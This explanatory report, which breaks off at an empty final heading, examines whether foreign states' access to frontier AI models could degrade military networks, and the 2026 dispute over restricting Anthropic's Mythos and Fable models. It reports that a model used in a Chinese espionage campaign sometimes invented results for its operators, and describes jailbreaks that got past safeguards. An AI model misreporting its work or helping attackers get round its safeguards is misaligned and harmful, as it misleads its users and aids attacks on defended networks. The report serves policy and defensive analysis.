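# Whether foreign adversaries' access to frontier AI models could degrade military digital systems

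## The models, the defence networks and the steps from access to damage

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. During 2026 the best of these models became able to find and exploit software flaws as well as human experts, and their developers and the US government began to restrict who may use them. Armed forces rely on software to move supplies, pass orders and aim weapons, so a foreign state with such a model might be able to disrupt another country's forces without firing at them. Governments have to judge how likely that is, and whether keeping the models from the public makes it less likely. Armed forces have also come to depend on commercial AI models for their own work, which makes them vulnerable in another way.

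Most of the public evidence concerns the United States, because American companies built many of the leading models and American auditors publish at least some of the problems they find in military computers. Here, a defence network means any computer system that armed forces rely on, even if military personnel never use it directly. Degrading one means making it slower, less available, less trustworthy or less secret, without destroying it.

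### The adversaries

When US officials refer to foreign adversaries in cyberspace, they nearly always mean China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, named those four and criminal ransomware groups in Senate testimony in March (ODNI, 2026). It expected them to keep breaking into government and private networks "to collect intelligence, create options for future disruption, and for financial gain". The mix of these aims differs by country. North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts probably brought in $2 billion in 2025, some of which pays for weapons, while China and Russia pose the most persistent and active threat. ODNI also expected AI to speed up cyber operations by both attackers and defenders.

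China gets by far the most attention, and the fullest public account of its aims is the Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). According to the report, China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, and its main concern in such a war is American intervention. Its cyber forces would try to slow that intervention by hampering decisions in Washington, frightening the public and disrupting troop deployments. They would probably start with logistics centres, the systems that carry orders and intelligence, and civilian targets of political or economic weight. They could cause delays without destroying anything, and a delay of a few days, though minor in a long war, could matter a great deal in the first week of an invasion.

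These are one government's judgements about its chief rival, and the published version omits most of the intelligence behind them. The intrusions are better established than their purpose. Chinese state-sponsored hackers broke into US critical infrastructure as late as 2024, in an operation called Volt Typhoon. The Department of War infers the purpose largely from the choice of targets, and it qualifies the inference with "probably".

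### Flaws, models and safeguards

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. NIST, the US standards institute, also counts weak procedures and controls, such as an account left open after its owner leaves. For example, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI developer Anthropic announced in April 2026, found a vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security that runs firewalls and other critical equipment. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

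An exploit is a working means of using a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage, and many vulnerabilities never have one. *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, Just Security's analysis of the Mythos announcement, puts the share of discovered flaws that anyone has exploited at 5 to 6 per cent. Building an exploit has usually taken human experts a long time. Mythos Preview built exploits as well as finding flaws. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws so that someone with an ordinary user's access could take complete control of the machine. The analysis identifies this ability to exploit flaws without human help, possibly within minutes or hours of finding them, as the real novelty.

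A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability. The maintainers of OpenBSD and Linux had patched both of those flaws before Anthropic described them. But a patch protects a machine only once it is installed, and for years the gap between release and installation has been weeks to months. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers do not yet know about, so it has no patch.

A model's abilities are stored in its parameters, or weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Most American developers keep their best models' weights on servers they control and sell only access, so they can monitor requests, refuse some and close accounts. Other models are open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and alter their weights, and no one can recall the copies afterwards. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) discusses a recent example, Kimi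 K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. A model of that size needs expensive hardware, but a state can afford it.

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic put on sale in June 2026, has filters for cybersecurity and other subjects. When a filter blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Stricter filters also block more harmless requests, including ordinary programming work.

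Safeguards also let a developer sell one model on two sets of terms. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same model, with Mythos 5 lacking some of the safeguards. Fable 5 went on general release to any paying or registered user, while access to Mythos 5 was restricted to vetted users.

### Five kinds of defence network

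Armed forces' public-facing and office systems are the easiest to reach. They include websites, email, personnel records and the equipment that lets staff log in from home, and they constantly exchange traffic with the internet. Early in 2024 the software company Ivanti disclosed five serious flaws in two remote-login products, one of which US forces used. The Pentagon Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Actions to Mitigate Ivanti Connect Secure* (2025) describes the response. Ivanti disclosed the first two flaws on 10 January and released its first patch on 31 January, and attempts to exploit the flaws multiplied in between. The headquarters that defends the Pentagon's networks issued nine orders in about seven weeks, some of which replaced earlier ones before units had finished carrying them out. One organisation, whose name is redacted, missed some of its devices because its inventory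 still listed them under the brand name Juniper.

Classified networks are kept separate from the public internet, and an isolated network has no direct connection to it. The best-known American example is SIPRNet, which carries information up to the level of secret. Software updates and files still have to get into these networks, people carry equipment in and out, and networks at different levels need to exchange some material. The connection guide from DISA, the agency that runs the Pentagon's shared networks, covers a gateway on the unclassified network and a buffer zone on SIPRNet. Users also plug in at physical access points. DoD OIG's *Followup Audit on the Military Departments' Security Safeguards Over SIPRNET Access Points* (2019) examined whether the services had fixed earlier weaknesses in the locks and log-ins at those points. According to FedScoop's *DOD IG*, a news report on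 the Inspector General's findings, the Army, Navy and Air Force left known problems on bases uncorrected. This evidence is old and does not show whether an outsider ever got through.

Weapons and platforms (aircraft, ships, vehicles) carry a great deal of software. Most have no standing link to the internet. They connect to other systems occasionally, through radio data links, maintenance computers and the mission data that crews load before setting out. A 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that Pentagon testers "routinely found mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities" in weapons under development and that programme officials often disputed the results, according to a passage quoted by MSSP Alert, a trade publication. A tester sitting at the system has an easier job than an enemy abroad, so the finding shows that the flaws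 existed but not who could have reached them.

Contractors' systems belong to the companies that supply the military and build and repair its equipment. They hold designs, maintenance records and delivery schedules, and they connect to the internet much as other companies' systems do. Some also connect to military networks so that contractors and the military can share work. The Pentagon sent its emergency orders about Ivanti to its own 45 network areas. A contractor's office network is outside that chain of command, so the military has to secure it mainly through contract terms.

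Bases also rely on civilian power, telecommunications and transport. They usually buy electricity from the local grid, and troops leave for a war by rail, port and airport. Utilities' office computers are on the internet, and their industrial controls often link to those offices or to suppliers who service them remotely. The software can be very old. In Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks explains that operators put off updates for years because equipment of different ages has to keep working together and one failure can set off others. Volt Typhoon targeted this kind of network, as did Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign inside several US telephone and internet companies in 2024.

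### Three kinds of degradation

Security engineers traditionally sort harm to a computer system into loss of confidentiality, where its information is no longer secret, loss of integrity, where users can no longer trust its data, and loss of availability, where users can't use it when they need it. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, uses the same three terms in its account of vulnerabilities.

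Stealing secrets is the most common aim of state hackers, and it does military damage even when every machine keeps running. For example, an enemy who has copied a deployment plan knows which port to watch. The Department of War says Chinese espionage can threaten military operations by extracting sensitive information about them. It adds that access gained for spying can later be used for an attack, so defenders who find an intruder often cannot tell whether it is spying or preparing to attack.

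As an example of lost availability, the same report states that China could at a minimum cause local, temporary disruption to critical infrastructure, such as a natural gas pipeline in the continental United States, for days to weeks. A base that depends on the pipeline's gas for heat or power would have to use its reserves. Flooding a logistics centre's servers with traffic during a mobilisation would also make them unavailable, but for less time.

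Lost trust in data is harder to picture and has fewer public examples. The Ivanti flaws would have allowed it. DoD OIG cites a warning from the security firm Mandiant that intruders could corrupt files as well as steal passwords. If an intruder changed a few hundred entries in a database of aircraft parts, the database would still work and nothing would have been stolen. Much of the damage would come from discovering the changes, because mechanics would then have to doubt every entry, and aircraft would stay on the ground while people counted parts by hand.

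### The five steps

According to IEEE, a flaw causes harm only if an attacker has both a path to it and the ability to exploit it. A military also cares whether its forces can still do their job. With that included, five conditions must all hold before an adversary's access to a frontier model leads to damage in a defence network.

1. The adversary has use of a capable model.
2. The model finds a usable flaw.
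3. The attacker can reach the system that has the flaw.
4. The intrusion impairs a function that matters.
5. The defenders do not detect it and recover in time.

An adversary can meet the first condition by opening an account, stealing access, downloading an open-weight model or building a model domestically. The second requires a vulnerability and an exploit that works on the version the target runs. The difficulty of meeting the third varies greatly between the five kinds of network. A remote-access device can be reached from anywhere on the internet, while a ship's fire-control computer may be reachable only through a maintenance contractor. Many real intrusions fail the fourth condition and so do not become military events, because the attackers end up in a system that has a backup or whose loss would go unnoticed for a week.

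The fifth step depends on the type of harm. If a server goes down, recovery in time means restoring it before it is needed for the operation. If a plan is stolen, its secrecy cannot be restored, so detection helps only if it comes before the plan is copied or leaves time to change it. If data is altered, defenders must find the changes and then restore a copy they have reason to trust, which can take much longer than restarting a machine.

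One real campaign shows how an attack can complete some of these steps and stall at others. In September 2025 Anthropic's own monitoring detected a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state with high confidence, using its commercial coding agent for espionage against roughly thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the attackers got round the safeguards and gave the AI an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The first condition was therefore met with an ordinary commercial product. The second and third were met only in some cases. The campaign produced a small number of successful intrusions, and the model sometimes invented results that its operators then had to check. Because the aim was espionage, the harm at the fourth step was lost secrecy.

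Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the campaigns seen up to the summer of 2026 that AI has so far scaled up attacks on familiar weaknesses such as missing patches and default passwords. They also cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Both observations should reassure the operators of well-run networks, but good maintenance does not remove flaws that nobody knows about. Mythos Preview found such flaws in software that skilled people had maintained carefully for decades.

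The chance of damage to any one target can understate the danger, because an adversary can try many targets and the first of the five steps, having a capable model, is common to all of them. If, purely for illustration, each step has an even chance of holding once the earlier ones have, the chance of damage to any one target is about 3 per cent. The chance of damage to at least one target is *p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*], where *p* is the chance that the adversary has a capable model, *q* is the chance that the other four steps hold at a given target, and *n* is the number of targets. This formula assumes that the targets are independent of one another. With *p* at one half, *q* at one sixteenth and fifty targets, the result is about 48 per cent, almost as high as *p* itself.

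With these made-up numbers, the result depends almost entirely on the first step, which is why restricting access attracts policymakers. But if a restriction barely lowers *p*, it does little to reduce the risk, and defenders have to reduce it at the later steps. Real targets are also not independent. Fifty bases that use the same remote-access product share its flaws, and one patch protects all fifty if they install it promptly.

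The steps also describe only the damage that a model adds. Volt Typhoon's hackers were inside American infrastructure before any of the 2026 models existed, so a state with many skilled hackers can do harm without a frontier model. A frontier model might let that state launch more attacks at once, at lower cost, and exploit flaws that its own people would not have found. A country with fewer skilled hackers could gain more.

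### The events of 2026 in outline

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected companies and software maintainers, under the name Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users. Three days later, as Kahn (2026) reported, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving either model to any foreign national, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone. On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for what Fortune (2026) described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers regained access to that model on 1 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released version 5.1 of both models on 1 September and version 5.2 on 9 November.

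## The case for restricting access, by the developer or by the government

Anthropic and the US government quarrelled publicly over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but they agree on most of the argument for restricting access. A model that helps defenders find flaws to fix can also help attackers find the same flaws to exploit. Hostile states have reason to want such a model, and they have trained people who could use it. If defenders get one first, they can fix flaws before hostile states get theirs, which should leave fewer to find.

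### Why a delay might help

Both sides accept that attack and defence draw on the same skill. Anthropic never presented Mythos Preview as a hacking tool, and its *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes the model's strength in security to its general ability with code, since a model that can understand and rewrite complex software can also find its weak points. A developer would therefore struggle to train a model that is excellent at programming but unable to find vulnerabilities. The developer can more easily control who uses the model and which requests it answers.

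By early June, some 50 organisations with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own code, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But much important code is open source, so anyone can read it, and an intelligence service with the same model could have searched it for flaws and kept the results to itself.

A state can also do more with a security flaw than most criminals can. An attacker who knows of a flaw must still reach the right machine and know what to disrupt once inside. Volt Typhoon's hackers had at least reached the right machines without a frontier model. Attackers who already know their targets may lack new flaws more than anything else.

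The argument for restricting access holds even if China eventually gains the ability. In April Anthropic wrote that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to developers with no commitment to using them safely (quoted in Willison, 2026). In June it said it expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. So the restriction gives defenders months, and its value depends on how they use that time.

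Suppose, hypothetically, that a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in a widely used product, and the product's maintainers can fix 100 a month. An adversary who gets the model on the first day has 1,000 flaws to choose from. One who gets it six months later still has 400, and may need only one. The delay therefore helps most if defenders fix the easily reached and most damaging flaws first, or if they have time to fix them all. This makes the choice of who gets early access nearly as important as the restriction itself.

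The best point in favour of waiting, I would argue on the policy's behalf, is that the two possible mistakes are unequal.

A developer that has waited too long can release the model the following week, but closing accounts after releasing it too early won't erase anyone's knowledge of the flaws they have already found.

### How Anthropic chose its users

Project Glasswing started in April with a short list of partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Broadcom and NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports the open-source Linux system. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, many of which could not otherwise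 have afforded the work.

On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to CTV News' *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners*. The new members came from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. The main test was how much harm a successful attack on the organisation's code would do. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

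Many of the new members were vendors whose code runs inside thousands of other organisations. This is a sensible way to distribute scarce access, since one vendor's patch can protect military bases where no one has used Mythos. It helps less with software that only the armed forces use, because its flaws will be found only if the government or its contractors search for them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* lists the US government among the users of Mythos 5, so some of that searching was at least possible.

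Two hundred organisations is still very few, given that Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the best cyber tools available. It has since expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security teams apply for fuller access to several of its models, including Mythos 5.2.

Price does little to restrict access. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 costs less than a third as much, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A state could easily afford either model, so keeping adversaries out depends on vetting users.

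Anthropic turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access, but applicants who hide where they come from are harder to vet. *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, by Osawa, reported that Chinese companies, including large technology firms, had been using Anthropic's ordinary models for some time despite its ban. Anthropic then began to ask some customers for a government photo ID and a picture of themselves. These checks probably stop commercial users better than they stop spies, because an intelligence service can get an identity document more easily than a start-up in Beijing can. Restricting a model to a short list of customers doesn't guarantee that only those customers get in either, as unauthorised use of Mythos has shown.

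### One model with two sets of safeguards

With Fable 5, Anthropic tried to sell Mythos 5's ability to everyone while blocking its dangerous uses. The filters that distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5 screen for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which is training another model on Fable's answers. They route such requests to Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete them, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

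Fortune (2026) reported that at least 95 per cent of sessions in Anthropic's early data ran on Fable from start to finish. This figure measures how rarely the filters intervened, but it does not show how many harmful requests got past them.

The better evidence comes from tests of the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic itself spent thousands of hours trying to break them in the weeks before the release. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of the model's cyber abilities. Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, which get some help from a model in particular circumstances. It also expected that somebody would eventually find a universal one.

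Anthropic responded with layered safeguards that aimed to make narrow jailbreaks yield little, make universal ones difficult to develop, and catch whatever got through by monitoring. For that monitoring, it stored all Fable traffic for 30 days, because a jailbreak may look harmless until staff compare it with other requests. Some business customers disliked this because they send the model confidential material and had contracts under which Anthropic kept nothing. Forrester also warned them that storing data makes government access more likely. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic announced an alternative in which automated monitoring would check requests stored on the customer's own systems, so Anthropic would not have to hold them.

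On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that releasing Mythos-level abilities to the public would need very robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. It released Fable 5 a week later. This is consistent if the safeguards were nearly ready, or if several imperfect safeguards are robust enough in combination. But outsiders had no way to check, and Anthropic stood to earn money from the release when it judged the safeguards good enough.

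Restricting access depends heavily on these filters, and more so with each new model. In Anthropic's published test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users could access, scored 78.3 per cent. Opus 5.5, from a cheaper class of model that Anthropic sells with safeguards, scored 81.3 per cent with those safeguards off. So by the autumn, a model outside the restricted class was, without its filters, slightly better at this particular skill than the restricted one. Someone who could reliably defeat the filters would have little need to become a vetted user.

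In November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its "misuse classifiers", the filters that detect harmful requests, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause is the strongest evidence that a developer will sometimes give up revenue for safety reasons without being ordered to, though Anthropic alone decides when the standard has been met.

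Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether anyone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how the developer tests them. If he is right, a careful company can sell a dangerous model fairly safely, and a government that wants to lower the risk should consider the quality of the safeguards before the nationality of the users.

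Other developers have also restricted access, partly under pressure. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 26 June an unnamed company, almost certainly OpenAI, released its newest models only to a small group of trusted partners. The company had shown the models to the government first, limited the release at the government's request, and shared its list of partners with officials. It called this a short-term step. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that OpenAI regarded the government's reviews as unsustainable. OpenAI also has a cyber version of GPT-6, which Anthropic included in its comparison of test results. Google, a rival of both companies, was among the first users of Mythos Preview through Glasswing.

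### The White House objection and the June letter

The government first intervened in April, when the White House objected to giving about 70 more users access to Mythos Preview. It cited security and a shortage of computing capacity. Adding users does create more chances of a leak, but the concern about capacity has nothing to do with adversaries. All of a model's customers share a limited supply of chips, and the White House did not want government work to be delayed. The larger expansion in June went ahead after what Anthropic described as several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others.

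The second intervention came ten days after that expansion. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

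According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick wrote of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or get them through someone else. He gave no facts to support this, and did not explain in the letter how it would happen or why the risk had become urgent three days after the release.

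A jailbreak emerged as the explanation, but accounts of it differ. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown it could get past Fable's safeguards, which he said enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the letter was a last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and Anthropic's.

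Anthropic said that it had seen a narrow jailbreak expose a handful of minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without a jailbreak. It added that defenders do this kind of work every day. When the controls ended, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, Anthropic said that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce demonstration code. Its 12 June statement did not mention the code. The code matters because building something that uses a flaw is a separate step from finding the flaw, and people were alarmed that Mythos could take that step, although one piece of code for a minor flaw is still far from a weapon.

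Mythos 5 was the first model to be restored, on 26 June, when Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. Fable 5 remained unavailable, even though it has more filters than Mythos. This makes sense if officials trusted a known list of customers more than they trusted filters, which was the opposite of the judgement Anthropic had made with Fable.

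On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls on both models, Lutnick withdrew them. He cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. These terms, some of which DW lists, are mostly promises about future conduct, so it is unclear how much safer Fable was on 30 June than on 12 June. Lutnick also kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

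### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick sent what is known as an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, can use such a letter to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for something it previously sold freely. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation. Officials have used these letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* found no earlier case of the United States using export controls on a particular frontier model.

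The letter was based on two legal provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A rule in the Export Administration Regulations lets the Bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

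Lawyers largely accepted that a model's weights could count as technology, but customers receive only the model's answers, not its weights. The Bureau had for years considered remote use of software to be a service, not an export. It published advisory opinions saying so in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown notes are still on the Bureau's website. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have little point if the government already had that power.

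Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a chat with Fable is such a release, because the user learns nothing about the model's weights, design or source code. The essay also offers the government's most promising counter-argument, which is distillation. If a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, access slowly transfers some of the technology. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this.

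Existing rules on software count against that argument. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. With effort, a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it, but the regulations exclude object code from the deemed export rule. If the chance of laborious copying does not justify applying the rule to object code, it is hard to see why it would justify applying it to a model.

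Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government and called its legal framework plausible on its face. He suggested that officials might treat dangerous answers as the export, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon could qualify. But the letter applied to the models as a whole, not to particular kinds of answers. To justify a complete ban on that theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which is disputed.

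The military intelligence rule fits the letter worst, because it concerns a short list of countries and Lutnick applied it to everyone who was neither American nor a permanent resident. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the government some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for turning that concern into a worldwide licence requirement. Nationality is also a poor guide to the threat. The rule shut out Canadian programmers at Legion LegalTech, an American company, but would not have stopped a Chinese officer with a stolen American account.

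Legion sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that no export category covers cloud access to a model, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported. It dropped the case when access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that had represented Legion. No court ruled on the question, so the Commerce Department could send the same letter again and face the same arguments.

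### The government's best reply

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. Members asked him whether a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted it. He would neither confirm nor deny the call, but said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and Kessler said the law did not require them to. For the future, he pointed to the voluntary testing arrangement in the president's June executive order and reminded companies that the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored it.

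There is a stronger defence than the one Kessler gave. Ten days before the letter, Anthropic had said that adequate safeguards did not yet exist. When it released Fable, it had said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak one day. An official who read those statements, and then heard from one of Anthropic's investors that the investor's own researchers had got past the filters, had reason to act before the weekend and sort out the details afterwards. Intelligence agencies may also know of foreign attempts to use the model that they can't disclose. And the government was able to reverse its mistake within three weeks, whereas a serious theft of flaws would have been permanent.

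This defence justifies a pause of a few days, but it explains much less well why Fable was the only public model that posed the danger. If GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, a foreign intelligence service could have used it instead, and switching off Fable would have done almost nothing to lower the chance that an adversary had a capable model. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models of comparable ability. Officials needed to answer the point about GPT-5.5 publicly, but they never did.

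The quarrel between Anthropic and the administration made matters worse. In February the Department of War had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which limits a company's defence business. When the June letter arrived, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. This does not show that the Commerce Department acted from spite, but with that history, a private letter with no stated evidence was about the least convincing form the decision could have taken.

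Supporters of the order also have to account for a security drawback. Users who lose a hosted model can turn to open-weight ones, and Fortune (2026) suggested that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI might gain customers as a result. A restriction partly defeats its own purpose if it drives allied companies to Chinese models.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing of frontier models for cyber and other risks two days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. In November he suggested that a federal standards centre might have legal power to decide when a pause was warranted. Both sides therefore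 think the government should be able to block a model, but they disagree about what it should have to show first.

Anthropic wants a published standard, outside testing and a process that applies to every company. The June letter implied that one narrow jailbreak is enough to recall a model. Anthropic fears that this standard would stop nearly all new releases, because every model has narrow jailbreaks. The administration prefers to keep its discretion. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A private letter is also faster to issue than a rule, and the government can base it on secret intelligence that a company will never see.

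A developer can restrict only its own models, and it has a financial interest in deciding that its safeguards are adequate. A government can set rules for all developers and has no product to sell, but it may act on weak evidence or for reasons it would rather not give, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has. Tests by people independent of both would help with these problems, provided that they compared models with one another. Knowing that someone can get past Fable's filters is not very useful without also knowing what that person could then do with Fable that they could not already do with other models.

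Within a week of the order, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in a letter whether the ability that worried the Commerce Department was also present in other public models, including open-weight ones, and whether officials had tested all of them against the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked for an answer by 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to its trusted partners. At the July hearing, Kessler said that the government makes independent assessments of frontier models, but S&P Global's account of his testimony includes no results.

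## The case for giving defenders wide access

Opponents of restriction point out that Project Glasswing's 200 or so partners are a tiny fraction of the organisations that need such tools. Other defenders, such as a port authority or a small firm that machines parts for the Navy, can use only what is on general release. Capable attackers have more options, including stolen accounts, jailbroken commercial models and open-weight models that nobody supervises. Opponents therefore argue that restriction keeps these tools from defenders who follow the rules, while attackers can still use something nearly as good.

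The argument for giving defenders wide access works only if attackers have good substitutes for frontier models and defenders can't use the same ones. Its supporters have put far more effort into showing that attackers have good substitutes than that defenders can't use them.

### The security executives' letter

On Sunday 14 June, two days after the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, Alex Stamos published an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Stamos is a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works at the security start-up Corridor. The letter had about 100 signatures by Monday, according to Fortune (2026), and nearly 150 by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC Media counted 126 in between, including at least 26 current or former security chiefs and 21 chief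 executives. Among the signatories were Joe Levy, who runs the security firm Sophos, Abhishek Arya, the Google engineer who founded the OSS-Fuzz testing project, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer. The signatories know the work well, but many also sell security products and so had commercial reasons to want the models back.

They mainly argued that Anthropic's Mythos models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits but "not uniquely good at these tasks", as quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. They said the jailbreak behind the order had only let Fable review code for security problems, which they did not consider an offensive ability. They wrote that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese open-weight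 model Kimi 2.7 could do something similar. They estimated that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones and thought Beijing probably had better models it had not published.

The signatories wanted the order withdrawn. They asked for future rules to be based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, with restrictions used only "to the minimal extent necessary". This was a more modest request than open access for everyone, because withdrawing the order would return Fable to the public with safeguards the signatories themselves called "aggressive", and Mythos 5 only to the vetted users who had it before.

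Zack Korman, who co-founded the AI security start-up Embroidery, complained that the letter's statements "contradict each other" and that most defenders would still lack Mythos even if the order were lifted. The statements are certainly in tension, because if these models are not uniquely good, defenders should have been able to manage without them for a few weeks. Many of the signatories said they regularly used other commercial and open-source models for security audits. Another critic, Davi Ottenheimer, opposed the order but objected that some signatories had described Mythos as a threat before playing it down.

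One argument for wide access is that defenders need the best model more than attackers do, because an attacker can succeed with a single flaw while a defender wants to find them all. Another is that defenders cannot freely switch to substitute models. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not."

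### Ondrejka and the Hugging Face investigation

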